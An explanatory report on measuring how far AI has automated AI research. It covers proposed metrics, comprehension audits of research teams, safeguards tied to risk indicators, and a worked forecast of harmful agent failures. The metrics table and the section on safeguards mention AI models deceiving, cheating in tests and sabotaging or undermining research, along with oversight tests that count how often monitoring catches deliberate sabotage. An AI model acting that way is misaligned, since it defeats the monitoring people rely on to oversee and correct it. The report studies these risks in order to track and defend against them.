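The first three entries come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The last two come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which argues that both November statements can be true. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus bases its determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company has observed from current models.

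Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare. Waiting for proof is riskier when research is faster. If the pace has doubled, six months spent confirming it bring a year's progress at the old rate. But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they have never seen, and even the measured pace depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

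People with good access to the evidence also interpret the threshold differently. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted by thezvi. METR wrote in its summary that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has promised a company report on where it stands in relation to its policy.

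### Fourteen measures of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. The last column gives their judgment of how feasible each metric is.

| Metric | What a company would measure | Feasibility |
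|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers | High |
| 2. Comparison trials | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate |
| 3. Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | High |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
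| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | High |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI's work | Moderate |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, by level of review | Low to moderate |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Low to moderate |
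| 11. Researchers | Headcount and the spread of performance | Moderate to high |
| 12. Use of compute | Division between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Moderate to high |
| 13. Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | High |
| 14. Permissions | Actions AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high |

Any rise or fall in most of these metrics could have a harmless explanation. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on everything else, its capital share is 60%. If its compute bill rises to $9 billion because chips have become more expensive, the share rises to 69% without any additional automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. A larger role for AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising. Companies would collect most of the data and might understate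 automation to avoid government intervention, so Chan and colleagues also want independent organisations to check the results.

Many metrics of AI activity are lagging indicators, so there may be less room to respond by the time a trend looks alarming. The relationship between automation and progress may also be far from linear. If automated steps took no time, research would be 5 times as fast with 80% of the work automated, 10 times as fast with 90% and 20 times as fast with 95%. Each additional percentage point would add more speed than the one before, so equal steps in the metric would not mean equal steps in risk.

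### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that metrics of this kind lag and do not show when to stop. They ask what value would indicate excessive risk, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level its published automation figures would lead to limits. They are too broad in calling the metrics lagging, since Chan and colleagues treat test scores as a leading indicator of automation. Their objection about a stopping point is stronger. For example, Anthropic could not decide whether to stop based only on a rise from 26% to 40% in the share of research that Claude leads.

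Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. Staff would get short notice so that they could not study for the meeting, and they would not be allowed to use AI to answer.

At least one person must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind the work, and the team must be familiar with its main results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't.

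| Grade | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Acceptable understanding of everything examined | None, though auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a part that is not critical | The team must fix the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A gap in something important, or a pattern of gaps | The company pauses release and internal use of anything that depends on the work until it fixes the gap |

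Repeated failures would suspend a unit's authority to release anything and require the company to withdraw the affected releases. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting didn't take place, the same restrictions would apply until it did, so a team couldn't avoid them by postponing it.

The audits need not cover everything. If a share f of projects would fail and auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

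1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But if 17 audits find no failures, the share of projects that would fail could still be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data on code review from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code.

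These figures may show the same amount of attention spread over more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average. Comments also fell on code without signs of AI use, which suggests other causes, although some of that code probably involved AI that left no trace. Bodkin and colleagues say that changes in such figures don't prove that understanding has declined, and would use them only to choose what to audit.

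An audit supplies the definite stopping point that a metric lacks, but that point depends on the auditors' judgment of what counts as a "critical" gap instead of a numerical threshold. The audit also tests whether people understand the work, not whether the work is safe, so a team that fully understood a dangerous model could pass. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at a leading developer, and Bodkin and colleagues say that its grading rules need refinement. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may also hesitate to fail it.

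### Pairing indicators with safeguards

A company can respond to a rising indicator by improving its safeguards instead of stopping the activity. Campos and colleagues (2025) propose specifying the safeguards required at each level of a risk indicator. Action is then triggered when the safeguards in place fall short of those required, so a company could accept more activity with strong safeguards than with weak ones.

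Suppose that

harm = activity × failures per action × share of failures that safeguards miss.

If an automatic check catches 90% of failures and activity doubles, the check must catch 95% to keep harm from rising. After two more doublings, it must catch 98.75%. If a company's activity doubles every four months, then every four months it would have to halve either the share of failures it misses or the rate at which failures occur.

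Pairing activity levels with safeguards works only if someone measures the safeguards as carefully as the activity. Chan and colleagues propose oversight tests that would do this by instructing an AI system to sabotage research and recording how often the monitoring catches it. The result is an estimate, because a model following such instructions in a test may behave differently from one that sabotages research unprompted. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their risk thresholds and safeguards, but it lets them choose the levels.

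### When would harm reach one case a day?

The following example shows what we can and can't forecast from an activity count. The share of irreversible actions, 0.8%, is what Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls, and all the other numbers are invented.

Suppose AI agents take 10 million actions a day, and one irreversible action in a million causes a harmful failure. Then there are 80,000 irreversible actions and 0.08 harmful failures a day, or about one every 12 days. Suppose also that activity doubles every four months, and that a regulator wants to act before failures reach one a day. If H is the present number of failures a day, the time left in months is

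4 × log₂(1 / H).

With H at 0.08, the time left is 14.6 months. If the failure rate is ten times higher, H is 0.8 and the time left is 1.3 months.

| Harmful failures per million irreversible actions | Failures a day now | Time until one a day | Actions a day at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 28 months | 1.25 billion |
| 1 | 0.08 | 15 months | 125 million |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 to 6 weeks | 12.5 million |

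All three rows have the same activity count, 10 million actions a day and doubling every four months, yet the time left ranges from weeks to more than two years. Each tenfold error in the failure rate moves the date by about 13 months. A doubling time of six months instead of four would also lengthen the 15 months to 22. But a regulator can track growth from the activity count and can't learn anything about failures from it.

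The right trigger level depends on the failure rate. If safeguards take six months to put in place, the regulator must act six months, or one and a half doublings of activity, before failures reach one a day. At one failure per million actions, the trigger is about 44 million actions a day, which leaves almost nine months to prepare. At ten failures per million, the trigger should have been about 4.4 million actions a day, which activity has already passed.

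A count of actions therefore gives a date only if the failure rate is known. In this example, a month of complete incident records would help considerably in estimating that rate, because the lower rate would produce about 2 failures in 30 days and the higher one about 24. But if only one failure in ten were recorded, the higher rate would also produce about 2 recorded failures, and the regulator could not tell whether 15 months or six weeks remained. The regulator would also need to check any estimate after each new model, because a model that failed half as often would delay the date by four months, and one that failed twice as often would bring it forward by four months.
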